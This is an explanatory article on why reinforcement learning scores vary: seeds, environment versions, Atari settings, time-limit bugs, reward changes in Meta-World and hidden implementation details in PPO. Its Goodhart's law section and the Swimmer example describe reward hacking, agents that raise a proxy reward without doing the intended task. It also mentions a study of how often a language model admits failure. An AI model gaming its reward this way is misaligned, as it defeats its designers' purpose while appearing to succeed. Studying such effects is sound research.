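# How small implementation choices decide reinforcement learning results, and how to judge a reported score

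## What a reinforcement learning score is and why it can mislead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by rewards. Researchers have used it to play Go and Atari games, to control simulated robots and to train language models on mathematics and code. They usually sum up the outcome in a score on a standard task and rank methods by it. But the score also depends on things that have little to do with the method, such as the version of the task, the settings, a line of code and the random numbers the program drew.

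### What goes into a score

In the Atari game Breakout, a player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball bouncing into rows of bricks. When a program learns to play, the program is called the agent and the game is its environment. Many times a second, the agent receives the current picture of the screen, picks an action (left, right or stay) and gets back the next picture along with a reward, here the points it has just won. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, usually a neural network that turns a picture into a probability for each action. One game is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return, which is what people normally mean by the score.

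Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. Most algorithms use a discounted version of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a brick that breaks a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one that breaks immediately. The agent therefore optimizes a slightly different quantity from the one in the results table.

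A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them, such as the Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment. A run is one complete training of an agent from scratch. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) trained an agent on Breakout for 20 million time steps in each run, pausing every 250,000 steps to record its mean score over 100 test games. A run uses random numbers to set the network's starting weights, make occasional exploratory moves, and choose the batch of past experience that the agent learns from at each update. The game can be random too. A later version of the Atari benchmark repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent picks.

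The seed is the number that starts these random draws. A training seed changes the agent that training produces, while an evaluation seed changes only how the tester samples a finished agent's behavior. A baseline is a method that researchers compare a new one against.

A typical line in a results table gives a score averaged over test games and then over a handful of runs, next to the same figure for a baseline. Each run is one draw from a distribution, which can be skewed. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the average return was about −425, but the most likely return for any one agent was −450, and some agents reached −250.

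### Why training amplifies small differences

Suppose two copies of a Breakout agent differ in a single early move. One slides right, catches the ball and breaks a brick, while the other slides left and loses the ball. The first copy has a reward to learn from and the second has none, so the next update changes their policies in different ways. The two policies then play differently and gather different experience, so the following update starts from policies that are further apart. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the "cascading effect" and see it as the reason reinforcement learning is so sensitive to small random differences.

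A program that learns to label photographs from a fixed dataset has no such loop, because its mistakes don't change which photographs it sees next. Its training can still be unstable. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks with all other randomness removed, and found that changing a single weight early in training reliably led the two networks to different solutions. But they trained the networks until they performed about equally well, so the pairs differed mainly in what they had learned. The effect also faded quickly as training went on. In reinforcement learning, the divergence also changes the data the program learns from, which can change its score.

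In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) show how much it matters who generates the data. They trained agents in pairs. The active agent played Atari games, while the passive agent learned from exactly the same data in the same order but never chose a move during training. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of game states, averaged over 57 games. In a second version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained active agent, and its play still deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. They attribute this to the network's poor value estimates for actions that are rare in its data. An agent that plays for itself tries the action it has overrated, gets less reward than it expected and corrects the estimate.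 Removing the loop between acting and learning to eliminate the variation would therefore also remove this necessary correction.

The initial difference can be tiny. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small language model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. An episode here is one written answer, and the reward depends on whether the answer is right. Across six versions of the run, they kept the seed and the data the same and changed only how the program split each batch for processing. The split makes no difference mathematically, but it changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding in the last digits. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 0.327 to 0.463 across the six versions, and the share of failures that the model admitted varied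 more, from 0.186 to 0.848. When they repeated one configuration exactly, all five repeats matched bit for bit.

The sensitivity also persisted later in training, whereas for Kwok and colleagues it was largely confined to the start. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at its halfway point and continued it ten times with different random draws. In the widest of eight such tests, the ten continuations ended with admission rates ranging from 0.112 to 0.880. The other tests mostly gave narrower spreads, and smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show as large an effect, so these figures are better read as an example of what can happen than as a typical case.

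Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, give good reason to doubt that large differences between runs are inherent to reinforcement learning. They trained agents to control simulated bodies from camera images, with 40 seeds per task, and saw that on some tasks much of the spread came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. Bad starting weights or bad first experiences did not seem to explain this, because pairs of runs that shared both ended up with almost uncorrelated scores. Instead, they found a numerical fault. The network's raw outputs grew so large that they fell on the flat part of the function that squashes each action into the range from −1 to 1, where the agent gets almost no learning signal. Rescaling the features in the network's next-to-last layer to a fixed length helped a great deal, and combined with other fixes it cut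 the average standard deviation over 21 tasks by a factor of more than 3.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to break the loop in which diverging policies gather diverging data by keeping policies close, so that they gather similar data and remain close. Their method makes the agent act more randomly wherever its two internal estimates of an action's value disagree, which stops separate runs from committing early to different habits. Over 18 control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of returns by around half, but learning was somewhat slower. The spread between runs therefore depends on the program and the task, and ordinary engineering can reduce it.

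### The algorithm and the program

A change like the rescaling used by Bjorck and colleagues takes a line or two of code, and someone describing the algorithm in a paper could easily leave it out. The paper describes the algorithm through an objective, an update rule and some pseudocode. Readers credit that algorithm with the score, but the score belongs to the program that ran. The program contains the algorithm plus a great many implementation details, which are choices that the description omits or mentions in passing. It also runs with particular hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, chosen before training) on particular hardware.

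Nagarajan and colleagues call an experiment replicable if someone can repeat it exactly and get the same numbers, and reproducible if someone can repeat it with minor differences and reach the same qualitative result. To achieve replicability, they gave every source of randomness in a Breakout agent its own seed and switched the graphics processor to deterministic arithmetic. Separate runs then ended with identical weights, but the same program still produced different learning curves on two different machines.

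Exact replication helps researchers find bugs and investigate results that others cannot match. It is weak evidence that the algorithm works well, because a deterministic program started from a lucky seed will return the same high score every time.

### Goodhart's law

The errors described so far could be bad luck, as likely to lower a score as to raise it. But errors tend to raise the score because people try to increase it and programs are designed to do the same.

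Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once someone optimizes it as a target. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, first published in 1975, reviewed the system of monetary control that the British authorities had adopted in 1971 and their troubles in running it. He warned that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its shorter wording in 1997, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

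Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a proxy, the thing measured, can come apart from the goal:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects the highest values also selects noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: optimization reaches values so unusual that the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register.
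- Causal: proxy and goal go together without the proxy producing the goal, so raising one does nothing for the other. If good answers happen to be long, selecting for length gives longer answers and no better ones, an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).
- Adversarial: someone with different aims games the proxy, as in the story (perhaps only a story) of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

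The law is qualified with "tends to" because pushing a measure too far may do real damage to the goal or may merely stop helping. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed, especially on how common very large gaps are.

In reinforcement learning, the law applies in two places. The first is training, where the agent optimizes a proxy reward that stands in for what the designer wants. Points are a decent proxy for playing Breakout well. For a robot that is supposed to walk, the designer has to write a formula, perhaps forward speed minus energy used, and training will favor any movement that scores well on it, whether or not it looks like walking. Raising the proxy reward while failing the designer's purpose is called reward hacking.

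Goodhart's law also applies when researchers try several versions of the code, several settings and several seeds, then keep what scores best. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, pointed to codebases that included a routine for finding the best random seed. This is a nearly pure case of regressional Goodhart, because choosing the winning seed raises the reported score without improving the algorithm. The more scores vary between runs, the more this selection can inflate the published number, even if no one acts in bad faith.

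### Three questions about a reported score

A reader can judge a result by asking three questions. Would training the agent again, with new seeds or on another machine, reproduce the result? Did the change the paper credits cause the improvement, or did some other difference between the two programs being compared? And is an agent with a higher score better at what people care about, as the paper claims?

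A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. An agent might exploit the same flaw in a reward formula on every run, producing a highly repeatable score that means little. A new method might reliably beat its baseline, but only because its program also rescaled the rewards. In the Countdown experiment, the solve rate was roughly the same from run to run, but the model's honesty about its failures was not, so even the first question, whether a result would repeat, has to specify which result.

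The study that made these problems widely known is Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. It covers four policy gradient algorithms, meaning methods that adjust the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the expected return:

- Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO)
- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)
- Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG)
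- Actor Critic using Kronecker-Factored Trust Region (ACKTR)

The tasks are locomotion problems in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Most of the experiments use Hopper, a one-legged body that falls over easily, and HalfCheetah, a more stable two-legged runner. Henderson and colleagues added Swimmer and Walker2d for the comparison across environments. They trained each agent for two million time steps, generally with five runs per configuration and the same five seeds throughout. They reported the mean return with its standard error.

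Henderson and colleagues then changed one thing at a time from a default setup: the size of the network, its activation function, the scale of the rewards, the environment, or the codebase from which they took a supposedly identical algorithm. To test the effect of random seeds, they ran one configuration ten times and compared the average of five runs with the average of the other five. Changing one factor at a time isolates its effect in that setup but only partly shows how the factors interact, and Henderson and colleagues stress that network size and other settings depend on each other. Five runs is also a small sample. Islam and colleagues had already advised researchers to average more than five, in a workshop paper that tried a smaller version of the same experiments on TRPO and DDPG.

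## Checking the environment

Henderson and colleagues used Hopper-v1. Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, no longer includes that version or anything older. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, keeps versions 2 to 4 for reproducing old results and recommends version 5. Other libraries have their own Hoppers, so a score "on Hopper" could come from any of several tasks.

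Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes a task in the usual way, as a Markov decision process with five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the distribution of starting states, the rule that produces the next state, and the reward function. Changing any of the five makes a different task, even if the name stays the same. Castro complains that researchers define their algorithms for the abstract process, test them on software, and seldom say exactly how the software implements the five parts.

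### Two robots called Hopper

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares the Hopper environment in Gym, OpenAI's predecessor to Gymnasium, with the one in the DeepMind Control Suite. Both run in MuJoCo, and in both the robot must hop forward without falling over.

The Gym robot has a torso, thigh, leg and foot, with three powered joints between them. Its reward at each step is a bonus for being "healthy" (roughly upright) plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for using large forces. The episode ends as soon as the robot falls. The DeepMind robot has an extra joint in its torso. Its reward is always between 0 and 1, and its episode runs for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls, so one that falls early can get zero reward for most of the episode.

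Voelcker and colleagues trained three algorithms on each version, with 30 seeds each. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns directly from experience. The other two, MBPO and ALM, also learn a model of how the environment behaves. On the Gym Hopper, both did at least as well as SAC. On the DeepMind Hopper, SAC struggled and the other two earned no reward. A researcher who tested on only one version would have good reason to either prefer the model-based methods or drop them, depending on the version.

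Early termination can't explain most of the gap. When Voelcker and colleagues ran the Gym Hopper with early termination switched off, MBPO did worse, but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before.

The choice of environment did seem to matter a great deal for a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which ignores the reward and tries to learn a set of behaviors that a second network can tell apart. "Diversity Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, showed it learning a variety of lively movements on the Gym Hopper. On the DeepMind version, the robot moved straight into a distinctive pose and stayed there. Motionless poses are easy to tell apart, and when a fall doesn't end the episode, nothing in DIAYN's objective favors movement.

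These results call for caution because all four algorithms were first published with results on Gym, and Voelcker and colleagues kept the original settings. Moderate retuning did not make MBPO or ALM succeed, but a more thorough search for settings might have. Another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, also does well on the DeepMind Hopper, so the failure is specific to these programs rather than a problem with model-based learning in general.

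Voelcker and colleagues argue that a difference in results between two hopping robots matters, even if different bodies naturally produce different results. Researchers care about Hopper only as a stand-in for a wider class of problems, and if a ranking doesn't carry over from one hopping robot to another, it is unclear what wider class it could describe. Their argument seems right, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of having developed the algorithms on Gym.

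A reader can sometimes tell from the scores which version of Hopper a paper used. The DeepMind version gives a reward of at most 1 per step for 1,000 steps, so no agent can score above 1,000. The best recent algorithms that Voelcker and colleagues knew of scored roughly 500 on it. Scores on the Gym version often reach 2,000 or 3,000.

### Endings and cut-offs

According to the Farama Foundation, a Hopper episode stops either by termination, when the robot becomes unhealthy, or by truncation, when 1,000 steps have passed. The return is added up the same way in both cases, but an agent should learn different things from them.

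Many agents learn by estimating values. The value of a state, v(s), is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from that state onward. The agent doesn't have to wait until the end of the episode to find out what this sum is. After each step, it can build a learning target from the reward r it has just received and its current estimate for the next state s′:

y = r + γ v(s′)

It then moves v(s) a little toward y. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping.

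If the robot has fallen, no more rewards can follow, so the target is just y = r. If the time limit has stopped the robot in mid-hop, it could have gone on earning rewards, so the target should still be r + γ v(s′) when the aim is a robot that hops indefinitely. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) calls it a common mistake to treat the cut-off as a true ending.

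Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step and never falls, with γ = 0.99. The true value at any step is then 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The correct target at the cut-off is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but the mistaken target is 1.

The agent usually can't observe how much time is left, so it gets a target of 1 for a state that looks just like others with targets near 100, and it learns a value in between. If every state looks the same and each episode lasts T steps, the mistake occurs on one step in T, and the agent's estimate v settles where v = 1 + 0.99 × (T − 1)/T × v. The error grows as training episodes get shorter, with the estimate falling from about 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps to 67 for 200 steps and 34 for 50 steps.

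The error can also grow as the agent improves, because a robot that falls less often reaches the time limit more often. Pardo and colleagues point out that this especially affects agents that learn from stored experience, because the stored cut-offs reflect how the agent used to behave.

With a corrected target, a PPO agent trained on Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. In another task, the agent had to push a cube to one goal after another. Trained in episodes of 50 steps and tested over 1,000, the corrected version reached far more goals than the standard one.

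Some tasks last for a fixed time, such as covering as much ground as possible in 300 steps. The time limit is then part of the task and y = r is the correct target at the end, but the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump once for a reward of 1, after which every further step gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this, and the best it can do is never jump.

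When PPO received the remaining time as an input, the simulated Hopper robot it trained learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance. That policy works well when the episode has a fixed length, but badly when the robot has to keep going. A paper therefore needs to state whether its task ends at a fixed time or continues indefinitely.

Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents without any of these corrections often perform fairly well. The time limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, or the observations may contain clues about elapsed time, such as the distance covered. A lower discount factor also shrinks the error.

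Gym made the mistake easy in older programs because it reported both kinds of ending through a single signal, "done". Gymnasium reports "terminated" and "truncated" separately. The *Changelog* for SLM Lab, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, explains this change to users updating their code. A programmer can still merge the two signals. To check, a reader can find the line that computes the learning target and see which signal sets the future value to zero.

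### Settings in the Atari games

Everyone who tests on Atari games uses the same emulator and game files, but *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers ran the games under many different protocols and often compared the scores anyway.

The most basic difference was randomness. The original console had no source of random numbers, so the same moves from the start of a game always led to the same result. To show how an algorithm could exploit this, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, which records the sequences of moves it has tried and replays the best one, occasionally making a random change to look for a better one. They compared it with the deep Q-network (DQN), the first algorithm to reach human-level scores on many of the games. On Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN 3,501.

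Sticky actions give the game a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the agent's previous action. With sticky actions added, the Brute's score on Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute dropped from 1,432 to 148, and DQN hardly changed. A high score in the deterministic version of a game can therefore come from memorizing one good sequence of actions. Sticky actions apply during training too, unlike the altered games that researchers use to test a finished agent.

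Other ways of adding randomness don't solve the problem as well. Many programs begin each game with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, but everything after that is still predictable, and methods like the Brute still do well. Some researchers have started agents from random points in games played by people. This changes what the score means, since an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer win the full 21 points.

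Four other settings also change the task:

- **Frame skip.** The agent usually chooses an action only once every four or five frames, and the game repeats that action in between. A training budget of 200 million frames gives the agent 50 million decisions with a skip of four, but only 40 million with a skip of five.
- **Loss of life.** In games with several lives, some programs end the training episode whenever the agent loses one. The agent then learns that losing a life wipes out all future reward. This can teach it to be careful, but it can also hurt its performance, and Machado and colleagues advise against it.
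- **Action set.** The joystick and button allow 18 actions, but many have no separate effect in a given game. Phoenix needs only 8. An agent with the reduced set has less to find out.
- **Episode length.** A longer limit gives a good player more time to collect points.

Castro tested the first three with DQN, using five seeds per game, and found that each could greatly affect the score. The table compares the settings in Machado and colleagues' benchmark with the defaults Castro listed in 2025.

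| Setting | Machado and colleagues | Defaults listed by Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repeating the previous action | 25% | 25% |
| Frame skip | 5 | 4 |
| Action set | all 18 | reduced for each game |
| Longest episode | 18,000 frames (5 minutes) | 108,000 frames (30 minutes) |
| Episode ends when a life is lost | no | no in Gymnasium and Dopamine, yes in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 |

As the last row shows, two people could train DQN on the same game, leave every setting at its default, and still train on different tasks because they installed different libraries. "We used the default settings" is only informative if the paper also names the library and its version.

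### Changes between versions

Libraries also change. The robot tasks in Gymnasium have gone through six numbered versions since 2016, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* gives their history. Version 1 corrected several configuration errors and, according to Gym's documentation, raised the time limit for the robot tasks to 1,000 steps. Version 2 changed the software that connects the tasks to the simulator. Version 3 let users modify parts of the task, including the reward function. Version 4 moved to a newer simulator and removed that option. Version 5 restored it and fixed several bugs.

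Some of those bugs had been in the benchmark for years. One walking robot had a friction of 1.9 under its left foot but 0.9 under its right. A penalty for hard contact with the ground or other objects had always been zero. Robots also received a bonus for being healthy on steps when they were not. In a task that ends when the robot falls, this last bug adds only one extra bonus per episode, but the Farama Foundation reports that fixing it made learning faster.

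The older results can still be valid, since every agent in a comparison may have faced the same mismatched feet. But a version 5 score for a new method can't be fairly compared with a version 2 score for its baseline.

Two experiments that use the same environment version can still differ if they use different releases of the simulator. The Farama Foundation warns that the simulator's exact behavior shifts slightly between releases because they perform floating-point operations in a different order. The same kind of rounding difference spread the Countdown results apart, but its effect on a robot task may not be as large.

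Bugs can be much more serious than a wrong friction value. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for September 2023 describe a fault in the setting where the robot gets a new goal after reaching the old one. The program moved the goal before it calculated the reward, so the reward was always zero, even when the robot had succeeded. An algorithm may have failed on this task because it never received a reward to learn from.

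An environment can also change without a new version number. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that this happened to Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, whose original reward functions were at some point overwritten without documentation. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one has a maximum of 10. The change was not visible in results tables because the benchmark's score is the percentage of attempts that succeed, whichever reward the agent learned from.

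Researchers then copied scores from earlier papers into new tables. One published comparison on a set of ten tasks gave a method called MOORE 88.7%, PaCo 85.4% and Soft Modularization 71.8%. The first two had trained on the new rewards and the third on the old. McLean and colleagues reran all three on the new rewards, with ten seeds each, and Soft Modularization moved from last place to first:

| Method | Published score | Rerun, old rewards | Rerun, new rewards |
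|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |

The new lead over MOORE is too small to mean much, and the rerun of PaCo fell well short of its published score, so these numbers are not a definitive ranking either. But the 17-point gap between MOORE and Soft Modularization disappeared when both learned from the same rewards. On the full set of 50 tasks, a published gap of about 12 points likewise shrank to less than one.

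The choice of reward didn't affect every algorithm this much. MAML, a method for learning to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with either set of rewards. McLean and colleagues have since released a version of Meta-World that lets the user choose between them.

### The choice of tasks

Even when a paper specifies every environment perfectly, the choice of which environments to include can decide which algorithm scores best. Henderson and colleagues ran four algorithms with their default settings on four tasks from the same library. The table gives the average return, with a 95% confidence interval in parentheses. The interval is meant to show how far the average could be off, given how few runs there were.

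| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5037 (3664–6574) | 3888 (2288–5131) | 1254.5 (999–1464) | 3043 (1920–4165) |
| Hopper | 1632 (607–2370) | 2546 (1875–3217) | 2965 (2854–3076) | 2715 (2589–2847) |
| Walker2d | 1582 (901–2174) | 2285 (1246–3235) | 3072 (2957–3183) | 2926 (2514–3361) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21–46) | 50 (42–55) | 214 (141–287) | 107 (101–118) |

DDPG scored four times as much as TRPO on HalfCheetah, but TRPO scored nearly twice as much as DDPG on Hopper. The intervals for the two algorithms don't overlap on either task, so bad luck with seeds is an unlikely explanation, even with only five runs. DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three tasks. A paper that showed only HalfCheetah could therefore make DDPG look like the best of the four algorithms, even if all its numbers were correct.

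Henderson and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in the robots' stability. DDPG explores by adding noise to its actions. HalfCheetah can absorb this noise, but on Hopper it can cause a sudden fall, and so many attempts end in failure that the agent has trouble estimating which actions are good. Hopper also gives a bonus of about 1 for every step the robot stays up, so an agent that only stays up for 1,000 steps collects about 1,000 points, and DDPG converged on this behavior.

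In Swimmer, an agent can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing without really swimming. Only TRPO's average was higher than that.

The same problem arises when researchers save computing time by running only some of the Atari games. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that adds several improvements to it, and found that their ranking could change dramatically depending on which games were used. Aitchison and colleagues have proposed standard sets of five and ten games, chosen statistically to preserve the ranking on the full benchmark. This is better than letting each author pick, but Castro would prefer researchers to rely less on the overall average and show the result for every game. Readers can then see whether a method wins on many games or owes its lead to a few.

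### What a report must state

To rebuild the environment behind a score, someone else needs the following:

- The library and its version, the full name of each task including its version number, and the release of the simulator. "Hopper-v5 in Gymnasium 1.0.0" is a good start, but the MuJoCo release is still missing.
- Every setting that affects the task, even those left at their defaults. For Atari, this means at least the five in the table of settings above, plus any idle moves at the start.
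- The reward function, including its version and any changes to it. If the program also rescales or clips rewards inside the learner, the paper should say so separately.
- The time limits in training and in testing, whether the agent can see the time remaining, and whether the learner treats a cut-off as a true ending.
- The discount factor used in training and the one used in scoring. The second is normally 1, meaning no discount, and it has to be the same for every method.
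- The amount of training in frames or steps, with a note on whether the count includes skipped frames. A count of episodes is not enough, because good agents often have longer episodes and so get more practice.
- The full list of tasks, the reason for choosing them, and which of them the authors used for tuning.

Publishing the code covers much of this, if it records the exact versions of the libraries it needs. McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers run baseline methods themselves instead of copying scores from old papers. If a table contains copied scores, the reader should check that each one came from the same version of the task, with the same settings, before comparing it with the table's other scores.

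## Checking which parts of the code earn the score

Even when two research groups train their algorithms on the same version of Hopper, with the same rewards and time limit, a gap in their scores may not come from the algorithms. Each group's program also contains dozens of other choices, any of which could explain the gap. Researchers separate these causes with an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component to measure its effect.

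The best-studied case is the comparison between TRPO and PPO. John Schulman and colleagues published TRPO in 2015 and PPO, a simpler successor, in 2017. PPO learned faster on many tasks, and most people credited this to one formula in the PPO paper.

### How TRPO and PPO change a policy

Both algorithms alternate between acting and learning. The agent follows its current policy for a fixed number of steps, often 2,048 on the robot tasks, while the program records every state, action and reward. The program then uses the recording to improve the policy, throws the recording away and starts again.

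For each recorded action, the program estimates an advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Actions with a positive advantage should become more likely, and actions with a negative advantage less likely. A ratio keeps track of the change:

ρ = probability of the action under the new policy ÷ its probability under the old policy

Every ratio ρ starts at 1. Both algorithms raise the average of ρA over the recording, but they can't raise it very far, because the recording only shows what happened under the old policy. If the new policy behaves very differently, the estimated advantages no longer apply to it. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the estimates to apply.

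TRPO maximizes the average of ρA under an explicit limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. In theory the limit applies in every state, but in practice the program limits the average divergence over the recorded states, using an approximation that takes a lot of computation.

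PPO drops the limit and changes the objective instead. It maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and had a probability of 10% under the old policy. If the new policy raises the probability to 12%, the ratio is 1.2 and the objective is 2.4. At 15%, ρA is 3 but the clipped term is still 2.4. The objective is the smaller of the two, so raising the probability beyond 12% doesn't increase it. If the probability has instead fallen to 5%, ρA is 1 and the clipped term is 1.6, so the objective is 1 and raising the probability again would increase it.

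### Nine additions to PPO

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's own PPO program, part of a library called Baselines. They found nine features that the paper left out or barely mentioned, and that the matching TRPO program lacked:

1. Value clipping. A second network estimates the value of each state, and the program trains it with a clipping formula much like the one for the policy.
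2. Reward scaling. The program divides each reward by a number that it keeps updating.
3. Initialization. The networks start with "orthogonal" random weights, whose size varies from layer to layer.
4. Learning rate annealing. On some tasks, the updates get smaller as training goes on.
5. Reward clipping. The program cuts rewards off at fixed limits, usually ±5 or ±10.
6. Observation normalization. The program shifts and rescales the agent's inputs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
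7. Observation clipping. It then cuts the inputs off too, usually at ±10.
8. Tanh activations. Between layers, the networks use the hyperbolic tangent, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1.
9. Gradient clipping. If the combined gradient for both networks is larger than 0.5, the program shrinks it to 0.5.

Engstrom and colleagues call these code-level optimizations because they change how the algorithm learns, unlike the choice between programming libraries, which isn't meant to change anything. None of them depends on PPO's formula, so a programmer could add them to almost any policy gradient algorithm.

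Reward scaling is the least obvious of the nine. The program keeps a running total R, which starts at 0. Each time a reward r arrives, it does three things:

1. It updates the total to γR + r, where γ is the discount factor.
2. It adds the new total to a running record and recalculates the standard deviation of all the totals so far.
3. It divides r by that standard deviation and passes the result to the learner.

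Because each reward is divided by the standard deviation of the totals, making every reward in the task 1,000 times larger would not change the numbers the learner receives. The same settings can therefore work on tasks with very different rewards. But the standard deviation also changes during training. If it grows from 10 to 50 as the agent improves, a reward of 1 that used to reach the learner as 0.1 now reaches it as 0.02.

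*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) documents the 37 choices someone would need to copy to reproduce OpenAI's PPO program: 13 for any task, 9 for Atari games, 9 for robots, 5 for networks with memory, and 1 for actions made up of several separate choices. Some look trivial. For example, Adam, the method that turns gradients into weight changes, uses a small constant that the program sets to 0.00001. The PPO paper doesn't mention this value, and the program doesn't let users change it. For Atari games, the program also divides pixel values by 255, and without this the policy's first update is enormous.

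Two of the details are surprising. On Atari games, the official program by default runs as many parallel copies of the game as the computer has processors, so the same command can give the learner different amounts of data per update on different machines. It also treats a time limit as a true ending, the mistake that Pardo and colleagues warned about. The blog's PPO deliberately copies this mistake to match the official program.

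### Separating the algorithm from the code

If PPO's program beats TRPO's, the cause could be PPO's formula or the additions. To separate these causes, Engstrom and colleagues built PPO-M ("minimal"), which has PPO's formula without the additions, and TRPO+, which has TRPO's update with them. Each average covers at least 80 trained agents, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Program | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
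|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (with additions) | 3292 [3157, 3426] | 2513 [2391, 2632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO-M (without) | 2735 [2602, 2866] | 2142 [2008, 2279] | 674 [656, 695] |
| TRPO+ (with additions) | 3050 [2976, 3126] | 2466 [2381, 2549] | 1030 [979, 1083] |
| TRPO (without) | 2791 [2709, 2873] | 2043 [1948, 2136] | 586 [576, 596] |

Subtracting one average from another gives the effect of each change:

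| Change | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the code to PPO's formula | +557 | +371 | +132 |
| Add the code to TRPO's update | +259 | +423 | +444 |
| Switch from TRPO to PPO, without the code | −56 | +99 | +88 |
| Switch from TRPO to PPO, with the code | +242 | +47 | −224 |

Engstrom and colleagues compare the largest effect, in either direction, of changing the algorithm with that of adding the extra code. On Walker2d, changing the algorithm moved the score by at most 242, and adding the code moved it by up to 557. The added code also had the larger effect on the other two tasks. They conclude that it accounts for most of PPO's lead over TRPO, and that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once both programs have the same additions.

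The numbers support the first conclusion better than the second. On Humanoid, TRPO+ scored 1030 and PPO scored 806, and their intervals are far apart, so the algorithm made a clear difference. The intervals are also separate on Humanoid without the additions and, narrowly, on Walker2d with them, which makes three of the six like-for-like comparisons. On Humanoid, PPO's formula did better than TRPO's update without the additions and worse with them.

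TRPO+ had an advantage in this experiment. Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of additions and let its KL limit change during training, but they ran PPO with OpenAI's fixed combination. This extra tuning may explain part of the 224-point gap.

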